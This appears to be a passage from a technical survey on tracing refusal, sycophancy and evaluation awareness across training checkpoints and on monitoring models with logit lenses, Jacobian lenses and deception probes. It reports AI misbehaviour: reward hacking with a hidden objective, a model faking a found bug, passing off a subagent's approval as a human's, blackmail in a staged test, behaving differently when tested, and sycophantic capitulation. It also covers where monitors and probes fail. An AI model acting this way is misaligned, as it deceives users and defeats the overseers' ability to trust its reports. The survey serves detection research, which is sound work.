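Developers would need to know beforehand what a deception monitor should measure. They can work this out from sources such as labelled honest and dishonest answers, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their frozen directions, or another model that already deceives. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest using circuits from smaller, better-understood models as a guide to large ones. But the new model may do the same thing in a different way, as networks with different seeds did even for addition.

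Howe concedes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. A plausible precursor of deception may well also have innocent uses. A model that deceives probably needs to keep track of what the user believes, but so does a model that teaches, negotiates or writes detective stories. As in the trap language, the component is useful whether or not the bad behaviour follows. Measuring how often monitoring for such a precursor raises false alarms would require training runs in which deception cannot develop, and a developer with only one expensive run does not have these.

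Dispositions also differ from skills. Networks had to build new circuits to learn modular addition and induction, but a chat model halfway through fine-tuning can already write a misleading sentence if asked. Becoming deceptive may only require it to use that ability more often, with no new circuit and no phase transition. In that case, the theory of sudden change would be of little help, and we would need fine-tuning experiments to find out whether misalignment emerges suddenly or late.

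## What released training checkpoints show about refusal, sycophancy and evaluation awareness

Ordinary chat models refuse harmful requests, give way to users who disagree with them, and sometimes remark that a question looks like a test. Researchers can look for the origins of these tendencies without training anything if they have the model's earlier checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models and for Tülu 3, its post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Pythia, an older open family, also comes with them. Most of the studies below compare one checkpoint each from the end of pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL.

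### Refusal before a model refuses

Developers want refusal, so the bad outcome is a model that lacks it or loses it. Arditi and colleagues tested whether chat training creates the refusal direction or whether the base model already has it. They took the direction from each of four chat models, then ran harmful and harmless instructions through the chat model and its base model. For each instruction, they computed the *cosine similarity* between the last token's activation and the direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. Since base models do not refuse by default, the researchers concluded that the representation exists before chat training, and that chat training makes the model use it to refuse.

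*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite for OLMo 2 1B, a 16-layer model. Labunets computed a refusal direction from each version's own activations, removed it while the model responded to 60 harmful prompts, and measured how far the refusal rate fell. Removing the direction had a negligible effect on the base model. It reduced refusals in the SFT version, which otherwise refused nearly every prompt, and reduced them much more in the DPO, RL and final versions, although the direction hardly changed after SFT.

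The base-model result is weaker evidence than it looks. The test detects a refusal direction by making refusals disappear, but the base model hardly refused anything to begin with, so the result would have been much the same whether or not the model had a usable refusal direction. Adding the direction and counting new refusals would have been more informative.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both removal and addition on three related models: the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. It uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and counts answers that begin with phrases such as "I can't".

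| Model tested, and source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused, before and after removal | Harmless prompts refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Base, own direction | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT, own direction | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT, base direction | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct, own direction | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct, SFT direction | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
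| Instruct, base direction | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

Adding its own direction made the base model refuse more than half of all harmless requests, so at least in this family a base model has something that can produce refusals. But the later models didn't depend on that direction, since removing it changed almost nothing. Removing the SFT model's own direction also left most of its refusals in place, which agrees with what Labunets saw in OLMo. The models in the table don't form a single training sequence, because Meta's Instruct model shares a base with the Tülu model but wasn't trained from it.

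Du and colleagues also found very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the two later ones. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that the base model's activations have higher cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose activations had only two numbers, and the chat model's refusal direction were (1, 0). In the base model, the average activation might be (3, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, −4) on harmless ones. Their cosine similarities with the chat direction are 0.60 and 0.24, so harmful prompts score clearly higher. But the base model's own difference in means is (2, 8), and its cosine similarity with the chat direction is only 0.24, because most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt is perpendicular to that direction. Du and colleagues also picked the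 most effective layer and token position for their directions, and directions from different layers can differ for that reason alone.

I think we can mostly reconcile the studies by saying that the base model represents harmfulness but that this representation drives refusal only later, though it can do so to varying degrees.

The Llama base model already refused a fifth of the harmful prompts. Earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Chat training seems to strengthen and redirect a weak connection formed in pretraining.

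Labunets offers a partial account of how training does this. Let $r$ be the first token of a refusal, $w_r$ the vector that the model's output layer assigns to that token, and $p_i$ the model's predicted probabilities on harmful prompt $i$. The gradient of the loss at the last layer's activation is

$$g_i = -w_r + W p_i,$$

where $W$ holds the output vectors of all tokens. Training moves activations against the gradient, and therefore towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", every harmful prompt pushes activations towards the same vector. In the final OLMo model, the changes that such training steps cause at layer 7 lined up moderately well with the refusal direction (an absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 for their main axis).

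A strong reading along the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse. A base model that answers almost anything can still give a high reading on harmful prompts. Probes that distinguish true statements from false ones carry over better from the base model to later models. Du and colleagues trained such probes on the base model and applied them unchanged to the later models, where their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that of probes trained directly on those models.

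### Matched checkpoints that later diverge

Refusal can also weaken after SFT, and a test at the end of SFT may not show how quickly this will happen. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by running the training stages themselves. They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint pretrained on about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through identical SFT, which included refusal training, and identical DPO on a general preference dataset.

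After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. DPO then lowered refusal rates on three sets of harmful prompts by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The drops differed most on XSTest, where they were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The other four copies had little or no more protection against the loss of refusals than the web copy.

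The safety text helped only if it came last, and it had almost no benefit when the extra text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. The same pattern appeared in Pythia 1B, and in OLMo when RL rewarded it for finding greatest common divisors. Both copies learned that task equally well, but the web copy lost far more of its refusals.

A behavioural test after SFT would have given the same result for the web and safety copies, although one later lost a third more of its refusals than the other. A measurement of the models' internals that could distinguish the two copies at that stage would provide an early warning, and this pair would be a good place to look for one.

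### How much a model yields, and on which questions

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to change an answer to suit the user when the user offers no new evidence. Researchers usually attribute it to preference training, since people tend to reward agreement. Two studies from October 2026 tested this explanation by tracking open models from their base versions to their released versions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They added a line such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how the probabilities changed. Counting changed answers alone would mix up how hard the suggestion pushes with how firmly the model held its answer, so they separated the two:

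$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{suggested})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested})},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the suggestion and $p$ the probability after it. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and option B 10%, and the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%. The lead falls from 2.08 to 0.22, a push of 1.86, and the answer stays the same. A less certain model that starts at 50% and 20% has a lead of only 0.92, so the same push would flip its answer.

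Post-training made the models' leads for their original answers two to twenty times larger, so they often flipped less than their base models even though suggestions moved them no less. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Of 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, 196 came out the same way in the base model and its released descendant. Some of the effect of suggestions isn't deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

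The results differed in conversation, where the researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This capitulation was already present after SFT, so preference training can't be its only source. In Tülu 3 it was worst after SFT, and preference training with DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

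In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They showed each model a short moral story, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and supplied a verdict as the model's own first answer. The user then either disagreed or said something neutral. To measure sycophancy, it is important to subtract how often models drop the verdict after a neutral reply from how often they drop it after disagreement. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict after 46% of neutral replies.

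Most of these models yielded to opposing opinions before any post-training, but they began doing so at different points. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The increase was 59 points after only 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first public checkpoint, while Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT. The effect typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base and released models.

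This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects, possibly because the tests differ. Huang and Cai supplied the model's initial answer, whereas Yao and colleagues let the model choose one. Huang and Cai's questions also had only two possible answers, so any objection implied the alternative. Yao and colleagues' base models changed their answers more often on two-option questions too. When a user named an alternative, the Llama base model switched on about half of the questions. It is therefore too strong to say that base models don't capitulate, and comparing training stages can point to a different origin for sycophancy depending on how the objection is worded.

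Huang and Cai's more surprising result concerns *which* questions a model yields on. For each checkpoint, they recorded how strongly pressure affected each of 240 questions, and called this the item map. They then asked how well an earlier map predicts the released model's map, beyond what one could predict from the earlier model's answers without pressure:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the map}}{\text{error without the map}}.$$

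A value of 0 means the earlier map adds nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. For base models the median was 0.03. The SFT checkpoint usually predicted part of the final map, and the DPO checkpoint most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a *sibling*, a model that another team post-trained from the same base, removed only 19%. The exceptions were OLMo 2 32B, where most of the map took its final form during RL, and some OLMo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RL and kept much of the base model's map.

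In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised one Llama descendant's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised another's only from 49% to 60%. If an auditor used Tülu 3 70B's DPO checkpoint to predict which fifth of the questions would be most sensitive to pressure in the final model, 90% of the picks would be correct. With a sibling model, 50% would be correct, and with guessing, 20%. A monitor that tracks only the average rate of yielding could show no change even if the model started yielding on different questions.

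Huang and Cai improved the predictions somewhat by adding activations from the residual stream, three-quarters of the way up the OLMo 3 and Llama models. In OLMo 3 32B, the base model's behaviour had removed very little of the error, and its activations removed a further 17% to 18%. That hints at an early internal signal, but activations from unrelated models also removed up to 11%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly touch. The results also don't locate sycophancy at that depth, because Huang and Cai chose the layer beforehand and found similar results halfway up in the cases they checked. Yao and colleagues used only output probabilities, so their study can't locate it either.

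### Recognising a test and saying so

Behavioural evaluations are less trustworthy if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in OLMo 3 7B and 32B after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL (the version after RL is called Think). At each stage they computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They checked whether this direction separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

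There was separation even in the base models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It improved markedly after SFT and then levelled off. The directions from SFT, DPO and Think were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their cosine similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

The researchers also sampled 3,000 responses per checkpoint and had GPT-5.4 look for any sign, however faint, that the model suspected an evaluation.

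| Responses with some sign of suspicion | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Probe scores and the frequency of written comments both rose at SFT. In the larger model, the comments became more frequent again by the Think stage, but probe scores stayed level. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the two measures was at most 0.19 in every model and layer, and in most models a random direction correlated with the comments about as well.

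The base model's probe reading is not clearly an early warning, even though it comes before the model says much about tests. Chat messages and benchmark questions differ in topic, style and length, and a model trained on internet text would probably learn to distinguish them by these features. Matching the 16 pairs reduces this problem but does not remove it from the test data. Even a perfect probe would show only that the base model can recognise a test, not that it is disposed to behave differently during one.

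Comparisons between training stages that use the written measure also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Heidari and colleagues gave the same judge looser instructions and asked for a score from 0 to 100, it found evaluation awareness in 57% to 67% of the later models' responses. They read 80 responses that scored highly under the looser instructions and zero under the stricter ones. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the others contained reasoning about the assigned role, so the looser figures are mostly noise.

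Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave checkpoints from within the training stages 444 harmful or adversarial prompts and counted explicit remarks about being evaluated in the model's chain of thought. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of chains of thought contained such a remark. The rate was high throughout the SFT checkpoints, fell sharply at DPO, and then rose about 1.5-fold during RL. The drop at DPO doesn't appear in Heidari and colleagues' figures for the 32B model, which come from different prompts and a different scoring rule.

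The SFT increase probably occurred because OLMo copied remarks about being tested from its training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the training answers to 6,735 safety prompts that SFT and DPO share, and found such remarks in 21% of the SFT answers, which a different model had written. A developer could have found these remarks by searching the data before training began.

The DPO drop is harder to explain. Remarks about testing appeared in 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is lower than 21%. A commenter on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* objected that DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so this data should have raised the rate. The objection seems right, and the cause may be some other property of the preferred answers. Another commenter pointed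 out that many of the remarks are about a user testing the model's limits, which is less worrying than remarks about an alignment audit.

### Dating an onset from released checkpoints

During SFT, OLMo 2 gains a working refusal direction, Yao and colleagues' models start giving in to a plain objection, and OLMo 3 gets better at separating tests from chats. But SFT introduces new data, a chat format and new training settings all at once, and it runs for a different length of time from the stages before and after it. Labunets, and separately Huang and Cai, warn that their comparisons can't isolate a cause. Lu and colleagues could isolate the effect of one ingredient because they trained the copies themselves.

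Tests designed for assistants also work poorly on base models. Yao and colleagues excluded the OLMo 2 base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's earliest checkpoints, no responses followed the chain-of-thought format, but by the end of pretraining 68% of responses did. Some of the apparent change in disposition at SFT may therefore come from the model becoming better able to take the test.

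Lead time is the hardest thing to recover from released checkpoints. In Heidari and colleagues' data, the probe improves and the written remarks increase somewhere between the base checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint. The observed lead is therefore zero, but either change could have preceded the other by almost the whole of SFT. A signal can also appear and disappear between checkpoints. When Labunets fine-tuned OLMo to refuse chemistry questions and tested it along the way, removing the refusal direction had its largest effect within a narrow range of training steps.

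More checkpoints help show when a behavior changes, as with the jump early in OLMo 3's midtraining, but even OLMo's are sometimes too sparse. The DPO stage has only one, and according to a comment on Bharadwaj and Kirk's post, the large rise in remarks about testing had already happened by step 1,000 of SFT. Narrowing that down required new training, so cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 SFT steps on the original data in the original order, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps (*OLMo-3-32B SFT*).

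## Reading a prediction layer by layer with the logit lens

Released checkpoints show roughly when in training a tendency appears. The logit lens instead tracks how a single checkpoint's prediction of the next word changes from layer to layer on a single prompt.

### From an activation to a list of words

A model normally converts only its final layer's activations into word probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers.

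The procedure starts with the residual stream $h_\ell$ at the last token of the prompt. The model's final normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. The *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

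$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

At the last layer, this is the model's actual output.

Suppose that a normalised activation has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (2, 0) for "Sorry", (0, 2) for "Sure" and (1, 1) for "The". If the activation at layer 10 is (0.2, 0.5), the scores are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7, which gives "Sorry" 24%, "Sure" 44% and "The" 32%. If the activation at layer 20 is (1.5, 0.2), the scores are 3.0, 0.4 and 1.7, which gives "Sorry" 74%, so a refusal became the most likely prediction somewhere between those two layers.

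At an earlier layer, the lens in effect sets all later updates to the residual stream to zero. It isn't obvious that this should give sensible words. One reason it does, nostalgebraist suggests, is that weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones, which would keep the layers in roughly the same format.

The test model was the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words that at least fitted the grammar, and layers after those gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in some layers before it became "oregressive".

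Barez and colleagues illustrate the usual pattern with a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B. The token C enters the top 20 predictions at layer 6, keeps rising, and ranks first only at the last layer. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, C would already be in the top 0.04% at layer 6, but the model would still predict a different token if it stopped there.

Some predictions form much later. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that was about to repeat the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have carried, in some other form, the information needed to copy the word. So a word's absence from a middle layer's list is weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

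### Correcting for the format of earlier layers

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer's activation is in the format the output step expects, and often it isn't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top prediction was often just the last input token.

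They measured the mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares a distribution $q$ with a reference $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the lens's reading and the model's output agree. If the output gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, while a middle layer's reading gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average word frequencies from the lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The lens therefore predicts some words too often whatever the prompt, and a word that a safety team is watching for could be one of them.

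Their *tuned lens* adds a translation step for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the activation to the last layer's format, and the offset $b_\ell$ approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})$, where $p_L$ is the model's final output. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction, right or wrong, so learning facts that the model lacks would not lower this average.

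The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and also worked on models where the logit lens had failed. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna. A developer might therefore be able to use one lens for a whole fine-tuning run, although the unembedding matrix can change during training.

However, the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps of a computation and jump to the output, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found. This follows from how its correction is learned. If harmful requests in its training text usually led to refusals, the lens could learn to rank "Sorry" first as soon as harmfulness was readable, several layers before the model had computed a refusal. The layer at which a word first appears would then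 partly reflect the lens's own prediction of the output.

### Where a refusal appears

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, applied the logit lens to chat models given harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the first layers decoded to meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24, the decoded tokens were words with an emotional tone, positive for harmless requests and negative for harmful ones. The remaining layers turned these into the opening words of a reply or a refusal. The refusal therefore appears in roughly the last quarter of the network, after a vaguer sign of it in the quarter before.

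Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of request within the first few layers, where the logit lens gave only noise. Those layers already contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, but not in a form that the output step could turn into a sensible word.

The base model, Llama-2-7B, had no such emotional stage. Its middle layers gave formatting words like "answer" for both kinds of request. This fits the evidence from checkpoints that base models already represent harmfulness and that chat training connects that representation to refusal.

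To compare models, Zhou and colleagues measured how consistent a layer's readings were across harmful prompts. They took the five words that appeared most often among the layer's top five guesses and averaged the share of prompts on which each one appeared. In Llama-2-7b-chat this score rose from 0.52 at layer 16 to 0.77 at layer 23, while in Vicuna 7B it fell from 0.27 to 0.12. Vicuna complied with 65% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training) and Llama with 5%. Across seven models, the correlation between average consistency and jailbreak success was −0.81. For plain harmful requests it was −0.52, which with seven models could easily be chance. Consistency may also partly measure how stereotyped a model's refusals are, since a model that always opens its refusals the same way will score high.

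On jailbreak prompts, the middle layers gave words with no clear tone. A monitor that checks for negative words would therefore be least reliable on these prompts, where monitoring matters most.

Refusal is also unusually easy to detect with a lens, because refusals tend to start with the same few words. Misleading and honest answers about an insurance policy could both start with "The", so the predicted first word might not distinguish them.

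### Correct answers that later layers replace

The middle layers sometimes favour a different answer from the one the model gives. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt. They compared prompts whose labels were all correct with prompts where they had systematically swapped the labels, so that all were wrong. They used the logit lens to read which label each layer favoured for a new item.

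Accuracy with right and wrong labels was similar until it diverged between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, at layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B and around layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2 7B. After that, accuracy rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. The table gives averages over 14 tasks for the full models and for the same models without their late layers.

| | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers removed |
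|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement is clear from these averages. Even for GPT-J, stopping early recovers just over a third of the 28 points lost to the wrong labels. The middle layers' predictions are correct more often than the output, but they are still far from reliable.

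The cause was mostly late attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples, much as induction heads copy tokens. Removing five of them from GPT-J narrowed the gap between right and wrong labels by an average of 39%. So the false answers came from imitating the prompt and aren't evidence that the model was lying about something it knew. Disagreement between layers isn't suspicious in itself, since GPT-2 also changed its answer from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive".

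Belrose and colleagues tried to use this idea to detect multiple-choice prompts with an added instruction telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded each answer's probability at every layer with the tuned lens and fitted an outlier detector to normal prompts only. One version had an AUROC of 1.00 on five of nine tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the others. But a baseline that used the raw activations of one middle layer did at least as well on all but one task. Translating activations into words makes them easier to read but loses some information.

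### Late layers and late learning

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to compare depth with training time. For each question in a set of tests, they found the layer at which the fully trained Pythia 12B settled on its top answer. They then used 143 checkpoints to find the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. Answers that settled late in training also tended to settle late in the network. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

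This reflects differences between questions, probably because hard ones take both more training and more layers, so it isn't evidence that shallow layers learn first.

### Words the model is not about to write

The logit and tuned lenses both read the next word. A newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to write at any later point. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed how the last layer's activation at position $t'$ responds to layer $\ell$'s activation at the same or an earlier position $t$, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

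$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_\ell^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method reduces to the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. Because $J_\ell$ comes from the effects of small changes, it picks up fewer mere associations than the tuned lens does.

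In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively deeper layers. Only the last few layers switched to "edly", the next piece of text. The first third of the network still gave mostly noise.

The lens can also show a decision as the model makes it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as one it had found. The word "fake" appeared in the lens readings as the model wrote "add", before it had written any word related to deception.

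A harder test for a lens is to detect a disposition on a prompt that gives the model no occasion to act on it. Gurnee and colleagues tried this, using a lens other than the logit lens, on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and neither word appeared when the logit lens was used on the misaligned model.

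They also applied the lens to four checkpoints of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the lens readings of the baseline. They were already common after fine-tuning on documents that described ways of cheating, before any RL. RL made them more common, and safety training reduced them only partly. Since the model learned to cheat during RL, the words gave an early warning. But they may partly reflect the subject of the documents, and four checkpoints are too few to measure how many training steps of warning the lens gives. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal at any checkpoint.

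So a lens can reveal a disposition that a prompt does not elicit, but not reliably. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, adds that deliberately training a model to be misaligned tends to make the training topic present all the time. A hidden objective that arose by accident might leave much less of a trace.

### Using a lens as a monitor

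Suppose the insurance company uses a logit lens to read each checkpoint of its sales model. If the company asks the model about the weather, the lens will mostly show words about the weather. If it asks whether a policy covers flooding, the lens may show "Yes" becoming the top prediction at layer 24, but the company needs to know the policy to tell whether that is a lie. A behavioural test needs much the same questions, so the company could simply let the model answer them. The lens adds information only where the middle layers contain words that the answer does not.

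A Jacobian lens with a list of suspicious words would cover more cases. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method's overhead, monitoring a small set of words adds almost nothing to the compute needed to generate text. Choosing the words is harder. "Fake" and "fraud" came up when Opus 4.6 passed off a subagent's approval as a human's, but also when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that someone had fed it fabricated search results, so the words alone don't show who is deceiving whom. Each reading also covers only single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may not appear at all.

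Like probe readings, lens readings are correlational, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the Jacobian lens finds. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the readings included "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The reviewer suspects that part of this effect came from preventing the model from writing those words, which would change the reasoning that followed.

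The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on the much smaller GPT-2. The reviewer considers the method clearly useful for suggesting what might be going on in a model but weaker for confirming it, and calls for data on false positives. One commenter had already tested whether the Jacobian lens could detect when a model silently followed hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 on new cases, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

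## Deception probes and the layer they read

A deception probe is a classifier that researchers fit to activations from honest and deceptive examples. It outputs a score, whereas a lens turns an activation into words that someone must then check for signs of deception. What the score means depends on the examples used to fit the probe and on the layer it reads.

### How to build one

In 2025 Apollo Research published a recipe that later studies keep using as a reference point. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented it at the UK AI Security Institute. The recipe pairs simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement stops a few words before its end, while it could still turn out true or false, so the main difference between the two groups is the instruction. The researchers record one layer's activations at the last few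 tokens and fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training gives the weights $w = (2, -1)$ and the offset $b = -0.5$. The activation (1.2, 0.4) gives $z = 1.5$ and a score of 0.82, while (0.3, 0.6) gives $z = -0.5$ and a score of 0.38.

A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that the model is lying with 82% probability, because real conversations don't look much like the training examples. The researchers therefore score many harmless answers to everyday requests and set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. Each answer's score is the average over its tokens. If the threshold were 0.90, neither of the two activations above would trigger an alarm.

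The way researchers set the threshold can change a probe's reported detection rate. Apollo's probe had detected 96% of the deceptive answers in a role-playing test. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies each answer by the average score across its tokens. When they corrected this, detection fell to 73.2%.

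At that rate, if 100 of the insurance company's 100,000 sales conversations contained a lie, the probe would flag about 73 of those 100, along with about 1,000 honest conversations. The company would have to check all the flagged conversations to find the lies.

The choice of token matters too. Cooney and colleagues' own probe adds a follow-up question, "did you lie?", and reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply. The rationale is that a lie may be easier to detect when the model has just had to assess its own answer.

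### Which layers work best

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer of two chat models. The models judged statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. The probes read the activation just before the model answered "True" or "False". They predicted the answer best around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, whatever the instruction. When the statements contained "and" or "or", the peak in Llama moved to layer 16.

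These probes predict the model's next word, not whether that word is a lie. A model lying about Tokyo and a model honestly mistaken about it would both answer "False", and the probe should predict "False" for both. Long and colleagues studied deception more directly by comparing SAE features. In Llama, the features under deceptive and truthful instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed similar across all layers. But some of that difference may come from the deceptive instruction itself, which tells the model that it is dishonest.

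A 2025 study by Gerard Boxo and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), also found that deception probes performed best in middle layers. The probes were close to chance in early layers, and their performance declined slightly after the middle layers.

However, choosing a probe's layer by its performance on the training data can pick a poor layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used held-out training examples to choose a layer for each published probe. Most of the chosen layers were near the middle of the network, but two of Apollo's probes would have been placed at layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that separates its examples that early is probably detecting the words in the prompt. For those two probes, the researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, which worked best on a separate set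 of role-played lies.

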